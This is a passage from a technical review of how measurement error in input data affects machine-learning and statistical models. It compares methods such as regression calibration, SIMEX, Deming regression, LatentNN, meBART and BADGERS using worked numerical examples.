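A support vector machine compares patients through a kernel, a function that turns the distance between two records into a similarity. The usual choice for curved boundaries is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²/2), where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The support measure machine compares distributions instead of points, using the average similarity over all pairs of values that the two patients could have. If both records are normal distributions, this average has a closed form, so the computer doesn't need to draw any random values:

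K(p, q) = exp(−½ (W_p − W_q)ᵀ (Σ_p + Σ_q + I/γ)⁻¹ (W_p − W_q)) / √det(γΣ_p + γΣ_q + I).

I is the identity matrix. With one input and γ = 1, two exact readings that are 2 apart have a similarity of 0.14. If each has an error variance of 0.5, the similarity rises to 0.26, because the true values may be closer than the readings. With the same error variance, the similarity of two identical readings falls from 1 to 0.71, because the true values may differ.

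If every record has the same error covariance, the denominator is a constant and the sum Σ_p + Σ_q only widens the kernel. An ordinary support vector machine with rescaled inputs and a different γ would give the same classifier, apart from the strength of its penalty. The support measure machine can therefore add something only if the error covariance differs between patients.

### The forest that redraws its data

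The third algorithm, the weighted re-sampling forest, builds many decision trees and combines their votes. For each tree, it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the training patients, with repeats allowed.
2. For each patient drawn, pick α at random between 0 and 1.
3. Pick a random point from the α-cut of that patient's fuzzy record.
4. Train the tree on these points as if they were exact measurements.

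Each tree therefore learns from its own noisy copy of the data, whereas in noise augmentation a single model learns from all the copies. With a linear model and a large sample, the two procedures would give the same slope. With trees, both smooth the classifier over the range of likely errors.

The forest adds less noise than it appears to. For the Gaussian fuzzy set above, the half-width of an α-cut is 1.46·√ln(1/α), and its average square over all α is 1.46². A point drawn uniformly from an interval has a variance of one third of the squared half-width, so the forest's noise has a variance of 1.46²/3, or a standard deviation of 0.84 instead of 1.46. In the running example, this rule would add a variance of 0.17 instead of 0.5 and give a slope of 1.20. If the blood test's error variance then rose from 0.5 to 1, the mean squared error would be 2.33, compared with 2.25 for matching noise and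 2.47 for no added noise. An analyst who wants the full amount can draw from the normal distribution instead.

### Time costs

Campagner and colleagues recommend imprecise data partly because training on it takes less time than training on copies. They give formulas for how the time grows with the numbers of patients (m), inputs (d) and copies (r). The last column shows the values of these formulas for their experiment, which had about 950 training patients, 20 inputs and 100 copies.

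| Method | Growth of training time | Steps in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Support measure machine | m²d³ | 7.2 billion |
| Support vector machine on copies | m²r² | 9.0 billion |
| Re-sampling forest | dm·log(m) | 0.19 million |
| Gradient boosting on copies | dmr·log(mr) | 31 million |

Such formulas leave out constant factors, so the step counts are only a rough guide. They suggest that the support measure machine saves almost no computation here, because 20³ is close to 100². But the d³ term comes from inverting a full covariance matrix. The experiment assumed independent errors, which make the inversion far faster, so the real saving was probably larger.

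The forest's speed advantage, a factor of about 170, is per tree. The paper's appendix multiplies the forest's computation by its 100 trees, but gradient boosting also builds 100 trees by default. The forest is faster mainly because each of its trees uses one copy, while each tree in gradient boosting uses all of them. Fuzzy sets contribute little to the speedup, and an ordinary forest that adds fresh normal noise for every tree would be just as fast.

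### What imprecise records add to a known error distribution

Treating the data as imprecise adds very little if repeated readings have established one error distribution for all records. The support measure machine becomes an ordinary support vector machine with a wider kernel, and the forest becomes a form of augmentation. Destercke lists a third option beside the optimistic and pessimistic ones, which is to average the loss over each record's distribution. For a linear model with squared-error loss, this gives exactly the ridge penalty of augmentation. Replacing a known distribution with a fuzzy set or an interval discards information. Centring an imprecise record on its reading also counts the error twice, as the perturbed values did in the blood-test experiment.

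The case for sets is stronger when no error distribution exists. Destercke points out that a patient's true value is fixed, even if unknown, and that there is no prior reason to describe ignorance about it with a probability. A laboratory may report "below the detection limit", a questionnaire may offer "6 to 10 cigarettes a day", and an old record may contain only a doctor's estimate. Intervals can represent such records without adding assumptions, and the same data set can also contain exact values. To use noise augmentation, the analyst would first have to invent a distribution for each imprecise record.

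### Answers that name several classes

Imprecision can also appear in a model's output. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the analyst considers possible. *Robustness Quantification* (De Bock, 2025) describes a credal classifier as one that returns every class that is most probable under at least one distribution in the set. If the most probable class differs between distributions, the classifier returns several classes.

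Suppose a classifier gives a patient a probability of 50% for a bacterial infection, 35% for a viral one and 15% for neither, and each figure could be off by 10 percentage points. The answer is then "bacterial or viral", because the probability of a viral infection could be 45% and that of a bacterial one 40%. "Neither" is excluded because its probability is at most 25%, while that of a bacterial infection is at least 40%. If each figure could be off by only 5 points, the answer would be "bacterial" alone.

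Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2022) call this way of reasoning sceptical, because it accepts only conclusions that hold under every possible model. They contrast it with min-max methods, which are cautious but still give a single answer. A sceptical answer may name several classes and still be useful, since a doctor told "bacterial or viral" can order another test. Classifiers that give such answers are harder to compare, however, because one that always names every class is never wrong but is useless. Destercke notes that the penalty for a wrong single answer is easy to write down, but that it is unclear how to penalise an answer with two or three classes.

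### Robustness quantification

The size of the credal set is also hard to justify, and in the example it determines whether the doctor sees one diagnosis or two. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) avoids choosing a size. It enlarges the set until the predicted class changes and reports the size at which that happens. A larger size means a more robust prediction. In the example, the diagnosis changes when the figures can be off by 7.5 percentage points, because both infections could then have a probability of 42.5%. Uncertainty quantification, the more common approach, instead tries to estimate how uncertain the prediction actually is.

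One of their measures mixes the classifier's distribution P, which covers inputs and class together, with an arbitrary distribution Q:

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

Let Δ be the difference between the probabilities of the two leading classes, each taken jointly with the patient's inputs. The most damaging Q puts all its probability on these inputs and the runner-up class. The prediction changes when (1 − ε)Δ = ε, so the robustness is

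ε = Δ / (1 + Δ).

This "global" measure can rank patients differently from the predicted probability. If 1% of patients have one set of blood results and 90% of them are infected, Δ is 0.009 − 0.001 = 0.008. If 10% have another set and 60% of them are infected, Δ is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. The prediction for the second group is less certain but more robust, since a small change to P matters less for results that many patients share. A "local" measure changes the classifier's individual parameters instead, and a computer has to search for the point at which the prediction changes.

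Robustness here means robustness to errors in the model's probabilities, not to errors in one patient's reading. Input error in the training data can still cause errors in those probabilities.

*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) tests the two approaches on 14 public data sets, comparing local robustness with global robustness and six measures of uncertainty. The classifiers are naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class, and generative forests, which are related to random forests but learn a joint distribution of inputs and class. For each measure, the study ranks the test cases by reliability, rejects the least reliable first and records the accuracy on the rest. The measure's score is this accuracy averaged over all rejection rates. The average scores below are calculated from the published results for the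 individual data sets.

| Classifier and training data | Data sets on which local robustness scored highest | Average score, local robustness | Average score, best uncertainty measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, all training data | 6 of 14 | 0.887 | 0.896 |
| Generative forest, all training data | 7 of 14 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 cases with corrupted inputs | 9 of 14 | 0.842 | 0.834 |

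In the last row, each input value in the training data had a 20% chance of being replaced by a different one, while the test inputs stayed clean. Local robustness did relatively better under this mismatch between training and use than with the full training data, but the advantage is small, averaging less than one percentage point of accuracy. With naive Bayes and the full training data, local robustness performed best on more data sets than any other measure but had a lower average score than the best uncertainty measure. Global robustness performed best on only one data set in the three settings combined.

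The researchers also combined the two approaches by averaging each case's positions in the two rankings, with weights learned from the training data. They report that the combination usually won, but many of these wins are ties in which one ranking received all the weight. With naive Bayes, combining uncertainty with local robustness beat both individual rankings on 4 of the 14 data sets, and combining it with global robustness did so on 8. With generative forests, the combination with local robustness beat both on only 2.

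Most classifiers in practical use, including ordinary random forests, learn only the probability of each class given the inputs, so they have no joint distribution to perturb. In his talk, De Bock derives a measure that works for them when at least one input is continuous. It is the probability of the most likely class divided by that of the second most likely. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (De Bock and Lassance, 2026) uses robustness in such models to choose among several classifiers case by case. But with only two classes, as in a yes-or-no diagnosis, De Bock's ratio is p/(1 − p), which ranks patients in the same order as the predicted probability p. It therefore can't identify any unreliable prediction that p alone wouldn't.

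## Estimating the true inputs together with the model

Measurement error flattens the relationship between an input and the outcome. Sometimes an analyst needs the relationship with the true input instead, for example to predict the effect of a drug that lowers a blood marker, or because a more precise blood test will soon replace the old one. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the nineteenth century, and recent methods extend their solutions to neural networks and decision trees. All of these methods need information about the size of the error. They often recover the true relationship well, but the resulting model predicts worse from ordinary noisy readings unless the analyst also corrects the readings.

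### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each reading with the best guess of the true value behind it:

1. Use repeated readings or a validation sample to estimate E[X|W], the average true value among cases with the same reading.
2. Replace every W in the training data with this estimate.
3. Fit the model to the new values as if they were exact.

In the running example, E[X|W] = λW, so a reading of 3 becomes 2 and a reading of −1.5 becomes −1. The inputs cover two thirds of their former range while the outcomes stay the same, so the fitted slope rises from 1.33 to 1.33/0.67 = 2, the true slope. Dividing the naive slope by λ gives the same result.

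If the model has other inputs, the estimate in step 1 must use them too. With the second, exactly measured marker (correlation 0.5), the best guess of the noisy marker's true level is 0.6 times its reading plus 0.2 times the exact marker. A model fitted to this guess and the exact marker has coefficients of 2 and 0 instead of 1.20 and 0.40, so the exact marker's coefficient no longer includes part of the noisy marker's effect.

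The calibration can fail if the validation sample comes from another population. Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design*, point out that E[X|W] depends on the distribution of true values, which often differs between studies. If the validation patients' true levels had a variance of 0.5 instead of 1, λ would be 0.5 there, and dividing by it would give a slope of 2.67. They therefore take only the instrument's behaviour from the validation study and everything else from the main study. In the example, the error variance of 0.5 comes from the validation study and the total variance of 1.5 from the main study, which gives λ = (1.5 − 0.5)/1.5 = 0.67 and the correct slope of 2.

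For curved relationships, regression calibration is approximate, because it corrects the scale of the input but doesn't undo the averaging over possible true values. In the earlier example, the probability of the outcome jumps from 0 to 1 at the average marker level, and 72% of patients with a reading of 0.5 have the outcome. Calibration replaces their reading with 0.33, so the fitted curve passes through 0.72 at that level, where the true probability is 1.

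### Simulation–extrapolation

Simulation–extrapolation (SIMEX), which Cook and Stefanski introduced in 1994, makes the error worse in order to find out what would happen without it. The analyst adds simulated noise to the inputs at several levels, refits the model many times at each level, and averages the results. A curve through these averages, extended back to zero error, gives the corrected estimate. In a large sample, the running example gives these slopes:

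| Added error variance | Total error variance | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.80 |

The slopes follow the curve 2/(1 + total error variance), which reaches 2 at zero error. In practice the analyst doesn't know this curve. A quadratic fitted to the five slopes gives 1.80 at zero error, and a straight line gives 1.56. Both are closer than 1.33 to the true slope of 2, but still too low.

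SIMEX works with any model that the analyst can refit, and it needs no formula for the effect of the error. But it usually needs a known error variance, as *Scalar-on-function regression with measurement error in the functional regressors* (2026) notes. It is also harder to use with several noisy inputs, because the simulated errors may have to be correlated in the same way as the real ones, and nobody knows what shape the extrapolation curve should have. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* describes a study of weight gain in pregnancy with up to 18 error-prone inputs, for which no SIMEX software is readily available.

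### How the two corrections compare

*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) applied both corrections to the relationship between blood pressure and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in pregnant women. Repeated readings gave a reliability of about 0.6 for a single blood pressure measurement.

| Method | Rise in creatinine per 10 mmHg (μmol/L) | 95% confidence interval |
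|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.18 | 0.14 to 2.23 |
| Regression calibration | 2.04 | 0.22 to 4.23 |
| SIMEX | 1.67 | 0.15 to 3.29 |

The choice of extrapolation curve can explain nearly all of the difference between the two corrections. If the true slope were 2.04, SIMEX with a quadratic curve should give about 1.68. The corrected intervals are wider because dividing an estimate by a number below 1 enlarges its random error as well as the estimate itself.

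In their simulations with straight-line and logistic models, the median bias was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19% for SIMEX. But with only 125 patients, the uncorrected slope of the straight-line model was closer to the truth on average than either correction, with a mean squared error of 0.015, compared with 0.019 for SIMEX and 0.026 for regression calibration. In small samples, the uncorrected slope can therefore be the better estimate even when the analyst wants the true slope.

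The ranking of the two corrections reverses when the relationship is curved. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) compared corrections on 1,500 simulated data sets. The teams that developed most of the analyses didn't know the true curves. Multiple imputation fills in several plausible true values for each person, and the Bayesian method estimates the true values together with the model. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated curve, multiplied by 1,000, for models built from penalised splines (smoothly joined curve segments).

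| Method | J-shape | Straight line | Low threshold | High threshold | Levelling off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inputs, for comparison | 5.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| SIMEX | 5.9 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| Regression calibration | 85.7 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 26.5 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Bayesian | 36.2 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 24.1 | 14.2 |
| Multiple imputation | 33.5 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 21.9 | 28.2 | 19.5 |

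Regression calibration did well on the straight line and badly on the J-shape, as we would expect from a method that doesn't undo the averaging. SIMEX's success is harder to explain. The researchers had expected the Bayesian method and multiple imputation to do best, followed by regression calibration and then SIMEX, and they are still investigating why SIMEX didn't come last.

Some of SIMEX's success may be luck. With natural splines, another family of curves, SIMEX had an error of 6.0 on the J-shape, compared with 14.6 for the same curves fitted to exact inputs. A correction can't supply more information than exact inputs do, so two biases probably cancelled. The published results don't include an uncorrected model, so they don't show how much any of the corrections helped.

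### Treating each true input as an unknown

Another approach estimates every patient's true input along with the model. In the linear case, the analyst looks for the slope b and the true inputs xᵢ that minimise

Σ (Wᵢ − xᵢ)² / var(U) + Σ (Yᵢ − b·xᵢ)² / var(ε).

The first sum ties each estimate to its reading, and the second ties it to the outcome. Dividing by the variances gives more weight to whichever is more precise. Ting derives the solution for a fixed slope, with r = var(ε)/var(U):

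xᵢ = (r·Wᵢ + b·Yᵢ) / (r + b²).

This is a weighted average of the reading and Yᵢ/b, the input that would explain the outcome perfectly. In the running example, r is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. For a training patient with a reading of 3 and an outcome of 4, the estimate at the true slope is 2.11. The reading gets only 11% of the weight because, at this slope, the true level can be estimated much more precisely from the outcome than from the reading.

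Putting these estimates back into the sum and minimising over b gives Deming regression:

b = [var(Y) − r·var(W) + √((var(Y) − r·var(W))² + 4r·cov(W, Y)²)] / (2·cov(W, Y)).

With the example's values, b = (3.5 + 4.5)/4 = 2. Ordinary least squares measures only the vertical distance from each point to the line, whereas Deming regression also allows for horizontal errors. W. Edwards Deming popularised the method in a 1943 book, but R. J. Adcock had published the case of equal error variances in 1878.

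### What the data alone cannot determine

Deming regression needs the ratio r. In the linear case with normal distributions, r cannot be estimated from data on W and Y, however large the sample, because such data contain no information about the relationship beyond the means, var(W), var(Y) and cov(W, Y). In the running example, var(W) is 1.5, var(Y) is 4.25 and cov(W, Y) is 2, and all four accounts below reproduce these values exactly.

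| Slope | Variance of true input | Variance of input error | Variance of outcome noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 1.60 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2.125 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0 |

Any slope between the first and the last fits equally well, so the slope is not identifiable. To choose among these slopes, the analyst must know one of the two error variances or their ratio, or have repeated readings from which to estimate the input error. If the true inputs are clearly not normally distributed, the shape of the data contains some information about the slope, but estimates that rely on it tend to be fragile.

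A wrong assumption about the error leads to a wrong slope. The next table shows the slopes from a large sample when the true error variance is 0.5. The last column repeats the calculation with an outcome noise of 4, so the marker explains only half of the outcome's variance. The analyst knows the outcome noise in both cases.

| Assumed error variance | Regression calibration | Deming, outcome noise 0.25 | Deming, outcome noise 4 |
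|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.67 | 2.04 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.06 | 2.56 |

For regression calibration, overestimating the error variance is more dangerous than underestimating it. The corrected slope grows without limit as the assumed error variance approaches the total variance of the readings, which is 1.5. Deming regression also uses the outcome noise, so it is less sensitive to the assumed error variance, especially when the outcome noise is small.

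But the outcome noise is easy to get wrong because it has to include everything that affects the outcome apart from X, not just the error in measuring the outcome. Suppose it is 4 but the analyst enters 0.25, the outcome's measurement error alone. Deming regression then gives a slope of 3.76.

When the error variance is uncertain, an analyst can repeat the correction over a plausible range. Nab and Groenwold did this for blood pressure, using error variances between 37 and 59, with 48 as their best guess. The slopes from regression calibration ranged from 1.75 to 2.38.

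### Neural networks: LatentNN

LatentNN, Ting's method for neural networks, replaces the straight line with a network f and minimises

Σ (Wᵢ − xᵢ)² / var(U) + Σ (Yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / var(ε)

over the network's weights and all the true inputs at once. No formula gives the solution, so the training program starts each xᵢ at its reading and adjusts it by gradient descent together with the weights. Weight decay keeps the network from fitting accidental arrangements of the inputs.

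Ting measures success by the slope of the predictions against the true outcomes, as in the experiment with y = 2x described earlier.

| Test | Standard network | LatentNN |
|---|---|---|
| y = 2x, error as large as the true spread | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| y = x³, error half the true spread | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| Three correlated inputs, error as large as the true spread | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Simulated star spectra, 3 wavelengths, 10% error | 0.2 | 0.5 |

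With 10 or 30 wavelengths, LatentNN reached at least 0.95 at every noise level tested. Three inputs were harder than one or ten. According to Ting, having several inputs makes the true values harder to estimate, and three are too few to compensate for one another's errors.

Ting recommends LatentNN when the error's standard deviation is less than about half that of the true inputs, or λ is at least 0.8. The running example, with a ratio of 0.71, falls outside this range. The method also adds one unknown for every input of every training case. For 50,000 stars and 100 wavelengths, that is 5 million unknowns, which one graphics processor can easily handle.

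For a new case, however, LatentNN enters the raw reading into the network. Training relied mainly on the outcome to correct the inputs, and a new case has no outcome yet. Without it, only the first term of the sum remains, and that term is smallest when x equals W. A reading of 3 in the running example would therefore give a prediction of 6 instead of 4.

The slopes in the table don't show this problem. In the first test, the trained network is almost exactly f(x) = 2x, so the error in each prediction is twice the error in the reading. The reading error is as large as the spread of the true inputs, so the mean squared error equals the variance of the outcome, apart from outcome noise. LatentNN therefore predicts no better than guessing the average outcome for every case. The standard network has about half that mean squared error, despite its slope of 0.5. Even at Ting's recommended limit,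 using the true line on raw readings gives a mean squared error 25% higher than using the naive line.

Ting also suggests choosing the weight decay that brings the slope on held-out cases closest to 1, which leads further in the same direction. In the running example, even the true relationship has a slope of only 0.94 because of noise in the outcomes, so tuning the slope to 1 would make the model too steep.

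### Decision trees: meBART

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up the outputs of many small decision trees and express the uncertainty of the result by drawing many plausible sets of trees. McCoy and colleagues extended the method to noisy inputs and call it meBART. Each round of the computation has two parts:

1. Update the trees, using the current estimates of the true inputs as if they were exact.
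2. For each training case, propose a slightly different true input. The more closely it fits the outcome, the reading and the assumed distribution of true inputs, the more likely the program is to accept it.

After thousands of rounds, the accepted values show how uncertain both the trees and the true inputs are. McCoy and colleagues treat the error variance as known.

They simulated 100 data sets for each of four functions of one input, with 100 training cases and a λ of 0.9. On exact test inputs, meBART had a lower median error than ordinary BART, a random forest and two linear models for all four functions. Its estimates of the true inputs were about 20% closer to the truth than the readings were. Multiplying each reading by λ would have brought them only 5% closer, so most of the improvement came from the outcomes. In simulations with five inputs, meBART's 95% intervals came closest to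 containing the truth 95% of the time at all four levels of error.

The advantage disappeared on noisy test inputs. The table shows the mean squared error on two medical data sets, with standard errors. In one, the models used the diversity of the patient's gut bacteria to predict how many days passed before transplanted stem cells began to produce blood. In the other, they predicted body mass index from self-reported exercise.

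| Data | Cases | Random forest | BART | meBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell transplants | 375 | 25.16 ± 2.13 | 19.12 ± 2.66 | 19.46 ± 2.85 |
| Body mass index | 809 | 75.46 ± 3.78 | 60.99 ± 3.49 | 59.99 ± 3.17 |

Each version does better in one comparison, by far less than the standard error. The table supports the discussion section, which describes performance on noisy inputs as similar, but not the abstract's claim of "superior predictive performance".

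McCoy and colleagues use a function that jumps from −1 to 1 at an input of 0 to explain the tie. For a reading of −0.2, meBART predicts almost −1. If the true input was above 0 and the outcome was 1, ordinary BART's more cautious prediction of about 0 has a smaller squared error. The principle is right but has little effect at this reading, because only 3% of such cases in their simulation have a true input above 0. The best prediction there is −0.94, close to meBART's. The effect is larger nearer the jump. At a reading of −0.05, about 32% of true inputs are above 0 and the best prediction is −0.36. Over all readings, applying the true function directly to noisy inputs would give a mean squared error of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the best prediction.

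### Many correlated inputs: BADGERS

*BADGERS* (Hu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a linear method for data with many related inputs, such as the activity of hundreds of genes. The method estimates the error variance from repeated measurements of each gene. It also uses a published network of related genes to help determine which genes' true levels may be strongly correlated and which coefficients should shrink by similar amounts.

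BADGERS, unlike LatentNN and meBART, also estimates the true inputs of new cases. It pulls each gene's reading towards the average and adjusts it using the readings of correlated genes, which can provide extra information about genes with few measurements.

The main simulations used 200 genes, each measured three times, to predict an outcome, with only 50 training cases. The genes' true levels had a variance of 1. The other methods received the average of the three measurements, and MEBoost and CoCoLasso, described earlier, also received the correct error variance. EMSHS is a Bayesian method that uses the gene network but ignores measurement error.

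| Method | Gene network | Error-aware training | Corrected test inputs | Mean squared error, error variance 2 | Mean squared error, error variance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | No | No | No | 12.1 | 23.9 |
| CoCoLasso | No | Yes | No | 11.9 | 24.4 |
| MEBoost | No | Yes | No | 12.4 | 24.7 |
| EMSHS | Yes | No | No | 9.3 | 20.4 |
| BADGERS | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9.0 | 17.3 |

Correcting only the coefficients didn't help here, as CoCoLasso and MEBoost did about as well as the plain lasso. The network helped at both levels of measurement error. BADGERS' lead over EMSHS grew from 3% to 15% as the measurement error increased, which suggests that handling this error helped too. But Hu and colleagues didn't test BADGERS with uncorrected test inputs, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from correcting them. Replacing the weakest quarter of the network's true links with random ones raised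 BADGERS' error to 9.7 and 19.1 at the two levels.

On real data the gains were small. For cognitive test scores in an Alzheimer's disease study with 722 participants, the mean squared error was 0.936 for BADGERS, 0.942 for MEBoost and 0.953 for the lasso. Predicting the average for everyone would give about 1, so none of the methods predicted the scores well. For the share of cancerous cells in the bone marrow of 531 myeloma patients, the errors were 0.749, 0.757 and 0.767, in the same order. MEBoost came second both times without correcting the test inputs. The researchers also appear to have selected the genes using all participants, including those in the test sets, which would make every method look better than it is.

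### Correcting the input as well as the model

A model of the true relationship expects true inputs. In the running example, an analyst can correct the model, the input, both or neither:

| Slope | Input used | Prediction for a reading of 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (naive) | Reading, W | 4 | 1.58 |
| 1.33 (naive) | Estimated true level, λW | 2.67 | 1.88 |
| 2 (corrected) | Reading, W | 6 | 2.25 |
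| 2 (corrected) | Estimated true level, λW | 4 | 1.58 |

Correcting both the slope and the input gives exactly the naive model's predictions, because the first correction divides the slope by λ and the second multiplies the reading by λ. A wrong error variance doesn't change these predictions, because the same wrong λ cancels. Correcting only one gives worse predictions than correcting neither.

Tests on exact inputs can't show that a model lacks a correction for noisy inputs. *A general algorithm for error-in-variables regression modelling using Monte Carlo expectation maximization* reports much better predictions from corrected models than from naive ones, even for test inputs shifted upwards by 0.5. Both the true and the estimated model receive the same input values in this test, so the score depends only on the coefficients. This suits predicting the effect of a change in the true input,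 such as a warmer climate, but not predicting from noisy readings.

Keeping the two corrections separate helps when the instrument changes, because the analyst only has to update the input correction. If the error variance of the blood test falls to 0.25, λ rises to 0.8 and the combined slope becomes 2 × 0.8 = 1.60, the best possible for the new test. Multiplying the naive slope by λ_use/λ_train gives the same result.

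In a curved model, a single corrected value isn't enough. In the example with the sudden jump, entering the estimated true level of 0.33 into the true function gives a prediction of 1 instead of 0.72. To get 0.72, the analyst has to average the function over all the true levels the patient could have.

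## Using each measurement's own uncertainty at prediction time

Many instruments report how precise each reading is. The error bars on a telescope's measurements are larger on hazy nights and for faint stars, and some sensors send an error estimate with every value. A model that ignores these estimates treats precise and imprecise readings alike, so it is not the best available predictor. An analyst can give the estimates to the model as extra inputs, or run the whole range of possible true values through a model of how the true inputs relate to the outcome.

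### What the error size is worth

Suppose that two analysers each take half of the readings in the running example, one with an error variance of 0.1 and the other with 1.9, so that the average is still 1. For a reading with error variance v, the reliability ratio is 1/(1 + v), so the best slope is 2/(1 + v). If a single linear rule has to cover all readings, its best slope is 1.

| Error variance | Best slope | Mean squared error with that slope | Mean squared error with a slope of 1 |
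|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| 1.9 | 0.69 | 2.87 | 3.15 |
| Average | | 1.74 | 2.25 |

The single rule has a mean squared error of 2.25, the same as if every reading had an error variance of 1. Weighting each reading by its own reliability lowers this by 23%, to 1.74. Most of the improvement comes from the precise readings, to which the single rule gives too little weight. For a reading of 3, the single rule predicts 3, but the best prediction is 5.45 if the reading came from the precise analyser and 2.07 if it came from the other.

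A flexible model that receives only the readings can recover a little of this. Extreme readings come more often from the imprecise analyser, so the best curve flattens towards its ends, which lowers the mean squared error to 2.16. More training data can't reduce the error below that for such a model.

### Error size as an extra input

The simplest way to use the error size is to add it to the model's inputs. The model can then learn from the outcomes how much weight to give a reading with a given error size, provided its form lets that weight depend on the error size. In this example, a linear model with separate terms for W and v still has a mean squared error of 2.25, because v alone doesn't predict the outcome. Adding the product W × v as a third term lowers it to 1.74. Neural networks and decision trees can learn such interactions without an added product term.

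This method also works when the error bars are consistently wrong. Suppose both analysers report standard deviations half as large as the real ones. An analyst who puts the reported values into the formula 2/(1 + v) gets a mean squared error of 2.40, which is worse than ignoring the reported values. A model trained with those values as inputs still reaches 1.74, because it learns how much error actually accompanies each reported value.

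Wrong error bars are common enough that astronomers train models to correct them. *Photometric Uncertainty Correction for Time-Domain Surveys* (2026), a case study with data from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, uses a neural network to multiply each reported uncertainty by a factor, which is above 1 if the uncertainty was too small and below 1 if it was too large. A cruder correction adds the same "error floor" to every measurement's uncertainty.

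The error size may also predict the outcome by itself. If nurses repeat the measurements of patients who look ill, a small error becomes a sign of illness. The model will use this sign, and its predictions will get worse if the nurses change which patients they remeasure.

### The experiment with convolutional networks

*The information of attribute uncertainties* (Rodrigues, Abramo and Hirata, 2021) tested the method on convolutional neural networks, which look for local patterns in images or sequences. Each simulated object consisted of 20 noisy points along a parabola, and the network had to decide whether the curve bent upwards or downwards. In the basic setting, the noise in each point had its own known standard deviation, between 0.05 and 0.55.

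At moderate noise levels, networks that received the error bars were more accurate than one that received only the points. They were nearly as accurate as a least-squares fit that weights every point by its precision, even though that fit uses the correct formula for the curves. Pairing each point with its own error bar worked slightly better than listing all the error bars after all the points.

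Enlarging the training set didn't close the gap at any size that Rodrigues and colleagues tried. They conclude that augmentation can't close it either, since altered copies of old objects add less information than new ones. They argue from a linear version of the problem that regularisation can't close it. With their averaged formulas, an estimate of the curvature that ignores the error bars has about four times the variance of one that uses them, and a penalty on the coefficients can't supply the missing information. They inferred both conclusions and didn't test them directly, but the running example supports them, because a model given only W can't get below 2.16 however the analyst trains it.

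The error bars also made the networks' confidence more trustworthy. Rodrigues and colleagues compared each network's confidence, after a simple conversion, with the probability from a full statistical analysis of the same object. When error sizes varied widely, the mean squared difference between the two was 0.039 without error bars and 0.009 with them. When the errors were nearly equal, it was about 0.005 to 0.006 either way.

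Error bars add nothing if they can be worked out from the reading itself. In a second experiment, the data were random counts, whose standard deviation is roughly the square root of the count, and all the networks were equally accurate. *Machine learning based Photometric Redshifts for Galaxies in the North Ecliptic Pole* (2025) estimates galaxies' redshifts, a measure of distance, from their brightness in up to 26 wavelength bands. Leaving out the brightness uncertainties hardly changed the accuracy of its random forest. This may be because faint galaxies have larger errors, so the brightness values probably contained most of the information in the error bars.

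Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025) also found a negative result in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* They gave networks both the input values and their standard deviations, then raised the stated standard deviations and checked whether the networks became less confident. The response was clear only for ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, and Flipout, which treats some of a network's weights as random. When the training data contained five levels of stated error, most methods produced networks that ignored it.

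A possible reason is that the procedure, as published, enters the original data point as the value and random numbers as its standard deviation, so the stated error is unrelated to any actual error in the value. If the program followed this description, a good model should ignore the standard deviation, and the experiment shows little about instruments whose error bars are informative.

### The distribution of the true input

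The other approach, uncertainty propagation, starts from a model f of the true relationship. The analyst describes the true input as a probability distribution and passes it through f to obtain a distribution of outcomes. Many applications omit this step. *Speeding up Gravitational Lens Mass Models with Machine Learning* (2026), for example, trains networks on exact simulated positions of galaxy images and applies them to measured positions without propagating the measurement errors. According to Ting, neural networks were developed in fields such as computer vision, where input noise is negligible, and their standard designs have little ability to handle it.

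Propagation needs the distribution of X given W. With classical error and normal distributions, and with values counted from their average, this distribution has

mean λW and variance λ·var(U).

For a reading of 3 with an error variance of 0.5, the true level has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1/3. The best prediction is again 4, with a variance of 1.58. If error sizes differ between records, each record has its own λ. For the two analysers above, a reading of 3 gives expected true levels of 2.73 and 1.03, and doubling these gives the same predictions as before, 5.45 and 2.07.

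A common mistake is to centre the distribution of true values on the reading. If the reading is 3, sampling true values around it with a variance of 0.5 makes a correct model predict 6 instead of 4. The error bar only describes how readings scatter around a true value, so the analyst also needs to know how common each true value is to work out which ones are likely given the reading.

Checking the average coverage of the intervals won't reveal this mistake. For a patient with a reading of 3, sampling around the reading gives a variance of 2.25 and a 95% interval from 3.06 to 8.94. Across all patients, intervals made this way contain 95% of outcomes, because 2.25 is also the mean squared error of the predictions 2W. But among patients with a reading of 3, the interval contains only 77% of outcomes. The correct interval for these patients, from 1.53 to 6.47, is narrower and contains 95% of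 their outcomes.

For Berkson error, centring on the recorded value is right, since the true values do scatter around it.

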